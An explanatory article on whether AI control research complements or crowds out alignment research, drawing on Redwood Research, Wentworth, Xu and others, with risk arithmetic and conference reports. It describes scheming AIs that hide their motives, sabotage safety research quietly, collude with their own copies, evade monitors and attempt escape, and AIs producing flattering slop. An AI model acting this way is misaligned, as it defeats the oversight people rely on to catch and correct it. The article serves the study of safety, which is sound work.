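# Does AI control research complement or crowd out work on aligning AI motivations?

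## What control research and alignment research do

AI alignment and AI control research both address the danger that a highly capable AI system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Alignment research tries to ensure that an AI's own motives do not lead it to cause serious harm. Control research tries to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI has such harmful motives (is "misaligned") and tries to get around its safeguards. For years, researchers who took the danger seriously worked mostly on alignment. Control became a separate field only in 2023 and 2024. It has grown quickly since, and safety researchers now disagree about whether it adds to alignment work or replaces some of it.

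### Two lines of defence

The distinction in its present form comes from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a January 2024 essay by the non-profit Redwood Research. The essay describes two ways a developer could be safe from a powerful AI. Alignment aims to ensure that the AI would not try to cause a catastrophe, and control aims to ensure that it could not succeed if it tried. A developer with both suffers a catastrophe only if both fail. *A Brief Explanation of AI Control*, a summary for newcomers, says that alignment work tries to produce AIs that are not trying to kill anyone, but that people ultimately care about whether the AIs succeed.

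Companies already run their security this way, by vetting the people they hire and also making sure that a dishonest employee who gets through cannot empty the accounts or steal the source code. Redwood argued that guarding against a few compromised employees is easier and more reliable than making sure that no employee is compromised. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, explained the limits of this comparison in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Probably fewer than one in a hundred Google employees is a spy, so a colleague who reviews a sensitive action is very likely honest. But copies of one AI model are probably either all scheming or all innocent, so a copy that reviews another copy's work may be on its side. On the other hand, a company controls almost everything its AIs see, and it can test a model with staged temptations far more often than it could test any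 employee.

Alignment and control also call for different kinds of evidence. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Redwood researcher Greenblatt explained why questions about motives are hard. Nobody knows exactly how an AI represents an intention or what would change one, so it can be unclear whether a given kind of training makes an AI more or less likely to turn on its developer. Watching the AI behave well does not settle the question, because a hostile AI waiting for a better moment to act would also behave well.

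Control researchers assume the worst about an AI's motives and ask what it is able to do. They test safeguards with a control evaluation, in which a team looks for the best attack the AI could mount and the developer then estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if the AI used it. Redwood counts the safeguards as successful if the developer catches the AI attempting an attack before it does catastrophic harm. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account by the safety organisation FAR.AI of the field's annual conference, says the approach's greatest merit is that it turns safety into a question about capabilities, which experiments can answer more easily than a question about motives.

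The same technique can serve alignment or control. Developers sometimes stage a situation in which an AI could do harm, to see whether it does. If it misbehaves and they train the behaviour away, they are relying on alignment. Greenblatt was wary of this because the training may have made the AI good or only better at hiding. If they instead treat the misbehaviour as proof of danger and reconsider whether to use the AI at all, they are relying on control. Redwood said that many research directions labelled as alignment are highly relevant to control. The two fields therefore differ more in their arguments for safety than in their techniques, and any count of who works on each is partly a matter of judgement.

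Redwood also objected to calling an AI "aligned" when safeguards merely contain it. A developer that relies on control is safe only while it stays vigilant, and the word "aligned" suggests that nobody needs to keep watch.

### Scheming, and how capable an AI control can hold

Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI hides bad motives and acts strategically to gain power later. Scheming is harder to deal with than an ordinary malfunction because the AI works against the people trying to detect it. It may behave well under test, sabotage experiments that could expose it, and cooperate with other copies of itself. At ControlConf, Alex Mallen of Redwood described a less coordinated form of misalignment in "fitness seekers", AIs that mostly care about scoring well on the current task. They can still do great damage, for instance by doing sloppy work on tasks that are hard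 for people to check. Control evaluations usually assume the AI is a schemer because schemers are the hardest opponents.

Whether control can work against a schemer depends on how capable the schemer is. Most control research concerns early transformative AI, meaning the first AIs that can greatly speed up research. These AIs are roughly as capable as human experts and well short of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Shlegeris described the early transformative stage to 80,000 Hours as one where an AI company runs perhaps 100,000 copies of a model in parallel, each about 15 times faster than a person, and they do almost all the work that its human researchers used to do.

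Redwood's case rests on the order in which AIs cross three thresholds. An AI is very dangerous once it could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures. It is "transformatively useful" once it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by greatly speeding up research and some other tasks, perhaps thirtyfold. It is uncontrollable once it can evade any safeguards a developer could feasibly apply. Redwood expects AIs to be both dangerous and useful for some time before they become uncontrollable. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, an essay that argues for shifting effort towards alignment, introduces the term "control window" for the range of capability in which a misaligned AI could take over without control measures but not with them.

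Control's proponents accept that it will stop working once the strongest AI is much more capable than its checkers. Those checkers are people and weaker AIs, which are trusted because they are not capable enough to scheme. Greenblatt gave the example of code that looks normal to a human even after a long review but opens a vulnerability no human would have thought of. Redwood wrote that it expects safety to be impossible for wildly superintelligent AI without alignment, or some other method that does not rely on the AI being unable to defeat the safeguards.

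The window may also be short. Redwood thought that if companies develop AI as fast as they can, the first uncontrollable AI could well arrive only six months or a year after the first useful one. Several speakers at ControlConf worked from a forecast in which an automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and superintelligence about a year later, in mid-2029. Those dates come from the fast end of the forecast, which its makers gave only a one-in-four chance.

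### The arithmetic of two layers

Engineers call the use of several safeguards, each a backup for the others, layered defence or defence in depth. With alignment and control as the two layers, the risk is a product:

risk of catastrophe = P(misaligned) × P(control fails | misaligned)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model is misaligned at 20%, and the chance that its safeguards would fail against a misaligned model at 25%. The risk is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Without safeguards it would be 20%, assuming a misaligned model could and would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The formula covers only catastrophes that a misaligned AI causes, not those caused by people misusing an obedient one.

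The developer must estimate the chance that control fails given that the AI is misaligned. The failure rate in everyday use is a poor guide to this, because a monitor may catch 98 of every 100 accidental errors, but a scheming AI would look for errors like the two it misses. Misalignment would also suggest that some of the developer's other assumptions are too optimistic. A scheming AI would already have passed the tests for scheming, so it is probably subtler than the developer thought. Something may also have gone wrong in training that weakens the safeguards.

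Redwood allows a wide margin for such errors. If control evaluations put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, Redwood would estimate the true chance at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluators may have missed the best attack or misjudged what the AI can do. In the example above, the total risk would be 0.2% using a measured 1%, and 1% to 4% using the corrected range.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states that several layers of protection work better than one only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. It examines overlap among seven alignment techniques and does not measure how much the failures of alignment and control overlap, but the same principle applies to them. If whatever makes an AI misaligned also makes its safeguards useless, the chance that control fails given misalignment is 100% and the risk goes back to 20%.

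### Complements, substitutes and crowding out

Two kinds of work are complements if more of one makes additional work on the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes that work less valuable. Crowding out is a separate effect, in which one kind of work reduces the people, money, attention or political will that go to the other. Control research could complement alignment research and still draw researchers away from it, or substitute for it without drawing any away.

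It is tempting to conclude from the formula that two layers of defence must be complements. The arithmetic points the other way.

| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Risk without control | Risk if control fails 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% |

If alignment progress halves the chance of misalignment, it reduces risk by ten percentage points when there is no control, but by only two and a half points when control is fairly good. Control and alignment are substitutes in this model because good control cuts the benefit of the same alignment progress to a quarter. Both are still worth having, and halving the chance of misalignment still halves the remaining risk.

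The answer can change if the model includes time. Suppose people must first survive a period in which control can keep them safe, then a later one in which only alignment can. Their overall chance of survival is the product of their chances in each period, so progress on either control or alignment makes progress on the other worth more. Controlled AIs might also do some of the alignment research, which is one of Redwood's main hopes for them. Whether control complements alignment therefore depends on what happens after the first dangerous AIs, which the simple formula leaves out.

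There are four ways in which control could displace alignment work:

- It could lower the research value of alignment, as in the table, by making the next alignment result matter less.
- It could draw people and money. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* offers a rough estimate that about 40 of some 750 full-time staff at established safety groups work on control, and about 180 on alignment.
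- It could weaken developers' caution through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes the activity feel safer. A company that would have held back a doubtful model might deploy it under guard.
- It could reduce public concern. Some people expect governments and companies to act only after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that leads people to take a danger seriously, and good safeguards could prevent the incident while the underlying problem remained.

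Changes in caution or public concern would also alter the formula's inputs. A developer that trusts its safeguards may accept a model with a 40% chance of misalignment when it would otherwise have insisted on 20%. If control fails a quarter of the time, this doubles the risk from 5% to 10%. Redwood said it would strongly prefer companies to have both alignment and control as lines of defence, and it thought control deserved an investment at least similar to the one in alignment.

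### How control became a field

Before AI control was a field, safety researchers in the 2010s discussed "boxing", or confining a very powerful system so tightly that it could do little. Greenblatt told AXRP that control differs from boxing in the AIs it is meant for and in how much freedom they have. Control researchers mostly picture AIs of roughly human ability that have broad permissions because they need to do a lot of work. The researchers therefore rely on observation as much as on confinement.

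Shlegeris gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for the earlier neglect of control research. While advanced AI seemed far away, it made sense to think about the endpoint, superintelligence, where control looks hopeless. Many people also imagined that companies would be careful and governments strict, so nobody would need to run an AI that might be scheming. As people came to expect advanced AI sooner and less caution from companies, the stage before superintelligence began to look more important.

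Redwood's first control paper appeared in 2023 and tested safeguards in a simple programming setting. When the January 2024 essay came out, Redwood knew of no other research that explicitly demonstrated control evaluations. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the field in the spring of 2025 still consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts and dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Sub Team Lead*, a job notice from the institute, describes a Control sub-team that works with Redwood, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

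Company policy lagged behind the research. *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit. In July 2025 it reported that Google DeepMind's safety framework already called for control evaluations and cited Redwood's 2023 work, but it found no public control plan at OpenAI or Meta. In November the institute again found none at OpenAI, and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic had researchers working on control.

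FAR.AI and Redwood held the second annual ControlConf in April 2026, with 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described the controls their companies were using internally. OpenAI was monitoring its own coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence, and reported that it had seen various kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. By then, Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests of whether a model can quietly sabotage a task. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security.

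Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap that June. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, described it as a way to secure the company's internal systems against "imperfectly aligned" AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) likened the approach to a defence against insider threats, since the company plans on the assumption that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight. Descriptions of the roadmap also reflect the wider dispute over control and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, called it a pivot away from the safety community's typical focus on alignment, whereas Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's safety and alignment team, described it to him as a plan in case alignment, the first line of defence, fails.

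The company said that a prototype monitor had reviewed about a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostile intent. This is useful experience with mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the same safeguards would fail against an AI that was trying to beat them, which is the rate used in the risk formula.

Using one frontier AI agent to monitor another had become typical by December 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute wrote that "alignment is not solved" and considers oversight more important as a result. Its pre-release tests of models also indicated that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI misbehaving are weakening.

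## The case for control as a second layer of defence

The main argument for control is that developers will probably use powerful AIs before anyone can tell whether those AIs are trustworthy, so developers need a way to survive misjudging them. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris set out this argument in the January 2024 essay from Redwood Research. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, later took it further in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, where he wrote that many alignment researchers could do more good by switching to control. Xu spent most of his own time on alignment, and none of the three presents control as a replacement for it.

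### Nobody can yet rule out scheming

Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of only one way to be confident that a model is not scheming, which is to show that it is too weak to scheme. They thought GPT-4 was too weak, but a much more capable model would not be, and its good behaviour would be little evidence that it was not scheming.

Experiments on the model have the same problem. The essay describes a researcher who wants to know whether honesty training carries over from one subject to another. The researcher trains a model to misbehave in certain situations, trains it to be honest about other matters, and then checks whether it admits the misbehaviour. An admission would suggest that the training works, but a model that was scheming from the start might admit it to make the researcher rely on a useless technique.

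In *AI Control*, a talk for FAR.AI, Shlegeris (2024) estimated the chance of scheming at 20% for AIs that could make AI research ten times faster, 35% for AIs that could replace the best human experts at every task, and 55% for AIs built with about a million times more effective computing power than that. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a developer can neither trust such a model nor be sure that it is dangerous.

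Shlegeris doubted that companies would refuse to deploy a model that might be scheming. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he would be surprised if developers could get the chance of scheming below 5% before AIs began to automate research. A company might deploy the model because a careless competitor was close behind, or because dangerous AIs had already escaped elsewhere. It could also retrain the model and test it again, but Shlegeris imagined a company that had done this seven times, found signs of misalignment every time and used up its best ideas.

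The essay acknowledges that people have less reason to want control if they think scheming is very unlikely or that a determined developer could prevent it. Shlegeris said that good news about alignment techniques would also make him less enthusiastic about control. In this respect he treats the two as substitutes, as they are in the simple risk formula.

### Testing what an AI can do

Developers already test for dangerous capabilities. METR, for example, examined whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could survive and spread on their own. A model incapable of serious harm needs no safeguards, but developers cannot use that argument once their models become more capable. Control evaluations test whether those models could still cause serious harm with their safeguards in place.

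Developers can measure a model's capabilities fairly well by training it on tasks, including ones that resemble parts of an attack, and testing its performance. They have no comparable way to determine a model's motivations.

The result is reassuring only if the red team, the people playing the attacker, is at least as good at finding attacks as the AI would be. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought this was achievable for early transformative AI. The red team has far more time to think, knows more about the safeguards, and can try again after failing, whereas an AI may be caught the first time it fails.

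They also wanted evaluators to give no credit to safeguards that depend on how a scheming model works inside. A detector that looks for danger signs in a model's internal activity might work well, but nobody knows how to confirm that it would catch one that is really scheming. They preferred "black-box" evaluations, which rely only on what the AI is unable to do.

Easier testing could also let outsiders check whether a company had met a standard of control it had committed to. Xu added that established security professionals could assess the argument for a control scheme, whereas many alignment proposals rest on disputed assumptions about how AIs think and learn. Even *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* grants that control is easier to grasp, since researchers agree more about what an attempted takeover would look like than about why an AI would become misaligned.

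"Easier" still leaves a lot of room for error. Redwood's correction raises a measured risk below 1% to between 5% and 20%. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's estimate of a 35% chance that AIs able to replace top experts would be scheming gives a total risk of about 2% to 7%. Without safeguards, the total would be 35% if every scheming model succeeded, so control would cut the risk by a factor of five to twenty, which is still a large gain. But a developer that reduced the measured risk from 1% to 0.1% might gain very little more, because most of the remaining risk would come from attacks the evaluators had missed.

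### Why useful AIs might still be controllable

The case for control also depends on some AIs being useful and dangerous before they become uncontrollable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris found it easy to defend the claim that some AIs will be both useful and dangerous. They want AIs to help align later models, find security holes, watch for rogue systems and enforce agreements between developers. An AI that could greatly speed up this work would need broad knowledge, planning and programming skills, and a good understanding of its own situation. Those abilities are probably also enough for it to survive on its own and gain power.

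The second part depends on those AIs not being far beyond any human team at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. If an AI were that far ahead at everything, a weaker predecessor would already have been useful. An AI could be that far ahead in a single dangerous field, but they thought this unlikely, because such skills tend to rise with general ability and language models have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people. They admitted they were generalising from few examples. They also described a case that control could not handle, in which an AI designs proteins that work in early tests and nobody can understand how.

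That leaves AIs that are not so far ahead but might still get past the defences. Greenblatt and Shlegeris offer less of a proof here, calling their belief "harder for us to succinctly justify". They reached it by thinking through many possible attacks and defences. They drew some encouragement from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects huge holdings by constantly looking for its own weaknesses. They thought an AI company's position was probably harder overall than Coinbase's, although the company's attacker could not keep trying once caught.

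Their optimism depends on having weaker models they can trust as checkers. They would be much more pessimistic if every model more capable than GPT-3 were secretly cooperating against its developers. But when an audience member asked Shlegeris how capable a model can get before it stops being trustworthy, he said this was the question to which Redwood had "the worst answer". His provisional rule was to stop trusting a model once it could plan around safeguards as well as a reasonably well-informed person with three minutes to think.

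It also matters whether people can read an AI's reasoning. Long stretches of hidden reasoning would help an AI to devise plans that the red team had missed. Shlegeris told Wiblin that he would be much less enthusiastic about control research if the AIs that automate research could do difficult work only by thinking it through in plain language, because developers could then read what they were thinking. If AIs are becoming harder to monitor, as the AI Security Institute reports, control research is more necessary, but control itself is also less likely to work.

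Greenblatt and Shlegeris used a simple calculation to argue that a developer would gain little by rushing past useful, controllable AIs to more powerful ones. Suppose that making all earlier human safety research obsolete would take 30 years at the normal pace, and that safeguards take three months to set up. With AIs that speed up research 30-fold, the research and setup together take one year and three months. With AIs that speed it up 3,000-fold, the research takes only a few days, but setup still takes three months. The developer saves about a year but has to manage a far more dangerous AI.

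They hoped developers would spend that year, and perhaps several more, at the controllable stage. They guessed that a few leading companies would be one to three years ahead of everyone else and could wait without losing their lead, but control does not make companies willing to wait.

### What catching an AI would change

Redwood Research's January 2024 essay *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that a developer that catches an AI trying to escape gains many new options. It predicts that the most important effect would be political. Everyone would know that there was a serious misalignment problem, so a shutdown until someone found a credible solution would be far more likely.

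This is why Redwood counts a catch as a success, and the choice has a large effect on the estimated risk. Shlegeris gave Wiblin the example of an AI that works in 100 different settings, where an attack in any one of them has a 90% chance of being caught and a 10% chance of succeeding. If catching the AI once ends the danger, it gets only one attempt, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 10% rather than approaching certainty, as the number of settings might suggest.

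Suppose instead that the developer catches an attack and carries on as before. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Shlegeris was far from sure that developers would stop. He already put the chance of misalignment at around 30%, so proof would raise his estimate only about threefold. Sceptics could dismiss the attempt as another odd thing AIs do. A rival company could say the developer had rigged the training to cause a scare. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* therefore sets out plans for developers that knowingly deploy scheming models, including the extreme case in which evidence of scheming has no direct value.

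A catch might still help a developer that carried on. Its staff could study the attempt, see how close it came to succeeding and use it to improve their detection methods. Shlegeris said that if they caught an AI on Tuesday, they might reasonably feel safer on Wednesday than on Monday. In the example above, if each catch halved the next attempt's chance of success, the risk over ten attempts would be about 19%. That is much lower than 65%, but still nearly twice the risk if the developer stopped after the first catch.

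### How control could help alignment

Proponents say control complements alignment research partly because it could protect that research. In *AI Control*, Shlegeris warned that a scheming AI doing safety research might produce wrong results to get people to adopt bad alignment techniques. This could happen before any AI was able to take over. In the discussion of *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, one reader argued that control could stop early scheming AIs from misdirecting alignment research, and so make later, more dangerous models better aligned.

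Control is weaker against an AI that sabotages research by quietly doing poor work than against one that attempts a single dramatic attack. Shlegeris told Wiblin that his team had only recently begun to focus on this quiet sabotage and had found the problem confusing. An attempt to break into a data centre is incriminating, but if a model were 10% worse at alignment research than at similar tasks, that would probably not convince anyone that it was sabotaging its work.

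Control could also give researchers more time. Xu expected the AIs driving a rapid acceleration of research to do some alignment work on the side, and wanted to keep them from escaping until they had finished it. A commenter on his post thought the extra time would be useful even if AIs did no alignment research, because people could study very capable models directly, and better evidence of danger might make it easier to argue for a pause.

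Xu also thought control could make partial progress on alignment more useful. He thought the important comparison was between how aligned an AI is and how aligned it needs to be before people can use it, and that good safeguards lower the requirement. He compared a developer without control to a hedge fund that interviews its staff carefully and then lets them take its trading strategies home on a USB stick.

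Control can also make alignment work more valuable. If an imperfectly aligned AI is too risky to use without safeguards but acceptable with them, control lets people benefit from the work that went into aligning it. The simple formula includes only the opposite effect, in which better control reduces the value of each alignment result. Both effects can occur, and which is larger depends on how much useful work people get out of the AI.

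### The cost, and the option of a single layer

According to the Redwood essay, controlling the models of early 2024 would have taken few resources. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that control would take perhaps 10% of a company's resources by the time AI assistance had doubled the company's speed. They stressed that nobody could estimate this figure well before companies had seriously tried to implement control efficiently.

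That is a modest expense for a company that has just doubled its pace, but its safety team may not get the money. Shlegeris gave Wiblin the example of a chief executive who dislikes the safety team but agrees to anything that costs up to 5% of the budget. A reasonable company in a hurry would also worry about the expense. If it relied on AIs for alignment research, any safeguard that slowed the AIs would slow that research too.

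Greenblatt and Shlegeris conceded that a developer under enough pressure might have to rely on only one layer of defence. They wrote that a company facing "massive inaction risk" might be right to deploy a model without control if it had some evidence that the model was not badly misaligned. It might also be right to deploy a model "known to be catastrophically misaligned" under control alone.

If the company knows that the model is misaligned, control is no longer a second layer of defence, because the first has already failed. Under the formula, the company's risk is then the chance that control fails, which is 5% to 20% on Redwood's corrected figures. That is nearly three times the risk from a model with a 35% chance of scheming.

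The concession is consistent with the rest of the argument. Control still prevents most of the harm if the company would otherwise have deployed the same model with no safeguards, but it makes a dangerous choice look acceptable if the company would otherwise have waited. Shlegeris is mostly thinking of the first kind of company. He described Redwood's work to Wiblin as harm reduction for a world where few people at AI companies care much about these risks, which makes the emergency a larger part of the case for control than it was in the original essay.

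### From "easier to test" to "more worth doing"

Companies have a good reason to use control because it is easier to evaluate, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris treated whether to research it as a separate decision. Research on control is worthwhile only if it would substantially improve the safeguards or the tests. It would not if control were so easy that ordinary supervision and computer security were enough, or so hard that no realistic effort would help. They thought the difficulty was somewhere between these extremes, and that for the next eight years control would be the more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming.

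They also said that a company with one strong team and one weak team should assign the strong one to control work. According to a reply to Xu's post, this advice was for a company about to build dangerously powerful AI, not for research in the years beforehand. Xu was advising researchers in those earlier years to switch from alignment to control. He argued that control was tractable and neglected, and naively guessed that his readers should divide about evenly between the two fields. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that tractable work is of little use unless it removes a bottleneck.

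Another reader of Xu's post doubted that researchers could divide themselves this way, since most safety research helps with both alignment and control. The reply was that this is true, and that the real distinction is between two reasons for thinking an AI is safe: that it couldn't do harm without being caught, or that it wouldn't do harm. Xu had listed several kinds of research that serve both alignment and control. For people who do such research, his advice may mean changing how they design experiments more than changing what they study.

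In a discussion with readers, *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* directly challenges the claim that control is easier to evaluate. It points out that a real schemer may use strategies very unlike the red team's. The AI's working environment may also have changed since the experiments, and so may the AI, for example because future models keep learning while they work. A safeguard's success in today's experiments might then give a developer little evidence of safety.

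One reader replied that developers will be able to rerun the experiments when it matters, on the actual model in the actual setting. Much of today's research is preparation for those later experiments. Some outside testing of real systems has already begun. In October 2026, Redwood Research published Shlegeris's red-teaming of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring.

The reply deals well with changes in the model and its surroundings, but less well with unforeseen strategies, because a red team can only test the attacks it thinks of, however realistic the setting. The red team's extra time and knowledge should make up for this while the AI is about as capable as its testers, but less so as the AI surpasses them. The developer would also have to work quickly. If setting up safeguards takes three months, as in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation, and uncontrollable AI arrives six months after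 useful AI, only three months remain for the useful work.

Rerunning the tests also helps only if companies do it and act on the results. When Shlegeris began working on control, he hoped companies would use it to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. By 2025 he thought a really high standard of proof so implausible that he had stopped thinking about it. Someone who had worked on Redwood's black-box research expressed a similar regret in the comments on Xu's post. Redwood had concentrated on black-box methods because they made it easier to build a cautious safety argument that others could check, and companies now seemed unlikely to make such arguments. If so, being easy to evaluate is less of an advantage for control, though simple safeguards could still stop many attacks.

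Control research could achieve its aims and still leave most of the risk of an AI takeover. Shlegeris told Wiblin that probably most of that risk comes from AIs smarter than the ones he was trying to control. Control can reduce the danger from those smarter AIs only if people make good use of the extra time it gives them and of the work they get from the earlier AIs.

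## The case for putting more effort into alignment

Some researchers accept that control would reduce risk somewhat but think most people could do more good by working on alignment. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argued that control addresses only a small part of the danger. In *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, Alec Harris (2026) argued that control will stop working soon after people start to need it. Neither argument relies on control doing harm, but both lead to the opposite of Xu's advice that many alignment researchers should switch to control.

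### Most of the danger comes later

Wentworth began with a deliberately simple two-stage model in which early transformative AI comes first and superintelligence follows. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved some hard technical problems. Nobody knows how to solve these problems yet, and control researchers hope that early AIs will help.

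Shlegeris focused on scheming mostly because he saw it as the main plausible way for the first very useful AIs to cause a catastrophe. Wentworth objected that most of the risk comes from later AIs. He thought 2% to 20% was a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. But he had heard many researchers give the same range for the total risk from AI, and he thought they were leaving out most of the risk.

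A numerical example illustrates Wentworth's point. As in the earlier model with two periods, humanity's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each stage. Perfect control would remove the risk from early scheming. If that risk was 2%, removing it would raise the overall chance of survival by about a fiftieth, and if it was 20%, by a quarter. Doubling the chance of getting through the second stage would double the overall chance. This comparison leaves out cost, and progress on early scheming might be much cheaper. One reader put invented numbers, including costs, into Wentworth's model and concluded that both fields deserved more money.

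Shlegeris agrees that most of the risk probably comes later. He and Wentworth disagree about how much early scheming would affect what happens afterwards, but this calculation treats the two stages as independent.

### From slop to disaster

Wentworth's main worry about early AI is slop, meaning research that looks sound but is not, produced without intent to deceive. An AI may produce slop because it has learned to write what people like to read or because it is imitating mediocre work.

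Wentworth described what he considers the typical path to disaster, based on how the major AI companies already behave:

1. A company builds an early transformative AI and finds that it can greatly speed up research, including alignment research.
2. The company's alignment team asks the AI to work out how to align superintelligence.
3. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first glance.
4. The team cannot test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. Its members are also poor judges of the proposal, because all their previous work was on aligning near-term AI.
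5. The company believes it has solved the problem. It applies the false solution and lets its AI improve itself faster.
6. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

No AI in this story schemes, so perfect safeguards against scheming would change nothing in it.

In some variants the company's leaders are at fault. They never ask the alignment team to work on superintelligence, or they want the team only to make the project look safe. Or they act in good faith, but their large organisation ends up using a simplified version of the team's solution that does not work.

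In other cases, the researchers fool themselves. The AI may flatter them with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. The researchers may ask it to criticise its own proposal or prove that it works, but an argument that convinces them is much easier to find than a real solution. They may also test the AI for scheming and correctly find none, but its research could still be wrong.

One reader objected that no technical research can fix reckless leadership, and that careless researchers would ruin all safety work, not only control. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding makes everyone else's job easier. In a mature subject such as electrical engineering, managers can use the knowledge, regulators can build on it, and average researchers can work without confusing themselves. He agreed that other areas of AI safety have the same problems to some extent. His argument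 therefore favours research that would give people a deep understanding of alignment, and counts against much existing alignment research as well as control.

Adding more stages to the model does not remove the difficulty. If there are several generations of AI before superintelligence, each must help align the next and get it to do good work on aligning the one after that. People have to start this chain correctly with the first AI, and safeguards that only stop that AI from attacking them do not ensure that its research is good.

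### Why a brilliant AI might still produce slop

A reader suggested to Wentworth that people would know AIs could produce more than slop if the AIs were solving old puzzles in physics and making surprising predictions that came true. Wentworth replied that he expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment.

Wentworth's reason is that people can check answers much more easily in some fields than in others. Training rewards correct answers where people can check them, but elsewhere it rewards whatever appeals to the people giving the scores, whose biases are predictable. He saw this pattern in the AIs of early 2025, which were most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check.

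Another reader thought that an AI as good at alignment research as he was would surely know when it was writing slop. Wentworth disagreed, giving the example of a language model that has learned only to predict text. The model might write research as good as this reader's when given one prompt, but accurately imitate a less competent person when given another, without working out what a better researcher would write. It would be able to do better, but nothing in its training would have encouraged that.

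This is a good argument against inferring from an AI's reliability in physics that it is also reliable in alignment. It is less convincing as a claim about all alignment research, because researchers can test some of that work on existing models. Slop is most dangerous in work on superintelligence, where nobody can run the decisive experiment in advance.

Findings from experiments on existing models may not carry over to later ones. Wentworth doubted that control research would teach people anything useful about superintelligence if its methods stopped working, and he had the same doubt about most alignment work on current kinds of AI. He imagined an AI that becomes much more capable by thinking at far greater length, until its written reasoning resembles the records of a simulated society. Nobody could read it all, and spot checks would miss the context. Some members of this society would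 probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned.

Their words would also be a poor guide to what the whole system did, just as a charity may talk constantly about reducing poverty but accomplish something different. If Wentworth is right, developers could lose one of their best ways to check an AI without the AI trying to hide anything.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but found it "very unconvincing" as an argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research would quite robustly reduce the overall risk, and that sceptics should explain why people could ignore the problem.

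In his example, if scheming AIs escaped, developers might feel forced to build a superintelligence they could not control, when they would otherwise have waited. Early scheming would then increase the risk at the second stage, even though the escaped AIs had not caused a catastrophe themselves. He did not try to estimate the size of such effects, because that would require a detailed forecast of how powerful AI will develop.

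Shlegeris also thought Wentworth had defined control too narrowly. He said control includes getting useful research from scheming AIs, although his team had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that is technically simpler. He thought control could also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models and from some AIs that misbehave without scheming. But the problem in Wentworth's story is getting useful research from AIs that are not scheming, which Shlegeris did not count as a control problem.

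About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither man had really answered the other. He had listed many failures he thought more likely than early scheming, and Shlegeris had replied that scheming still seemed important. Wentworth expected early scheming to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite. Wentworth wrote that "we haven't had that debate" and that not every debate is worth having.

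Wentworth had sketched some reasons for his view in the original discussion. The critical AIs might arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the best human scientists. Reading an AI's reasoning might be enough to deal with scheming. AIs might not scheme by default, or they might scheme but fail because they did not fully cooperate. The future might be strange enough to make the whole picture wrong. He thought these possibilities together were far more likely than the standard story of scheming.

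Shlegeris estimates a 35% chance of scheming for AIs that could replace the best experts, which is below even odds but high enough to justify serious precautions. The possibilities Wentworth raises would together have to be very likely to make control unimportant, and he didn't estimate their probability.

### What if the AI is also scheming?

One commenter pointed out that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is also scheming. A team looking for honest mistakes can usually assume that the AI is not hiding them. A scheming AI could place errors where the team is least likely to look, then help the team convince itself that the work is sound.

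Wentworth accepted the point but thought AIs would probably not scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle. He said that if scheming and slop both stayed at their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the greater barrier to using AIs to align superintelligence.

Shlegeris gave an example of how basic techniques might catch deliberate errors. Suppose people ask an AI for a number that would take a person eight hours to work out, and worry that it occasionally lies. They could ask it to explain its reasoning and ask the question again in different words. A lying AI would then have to give consistent explanations that led to the same wrong answer, which he thought would be hard.

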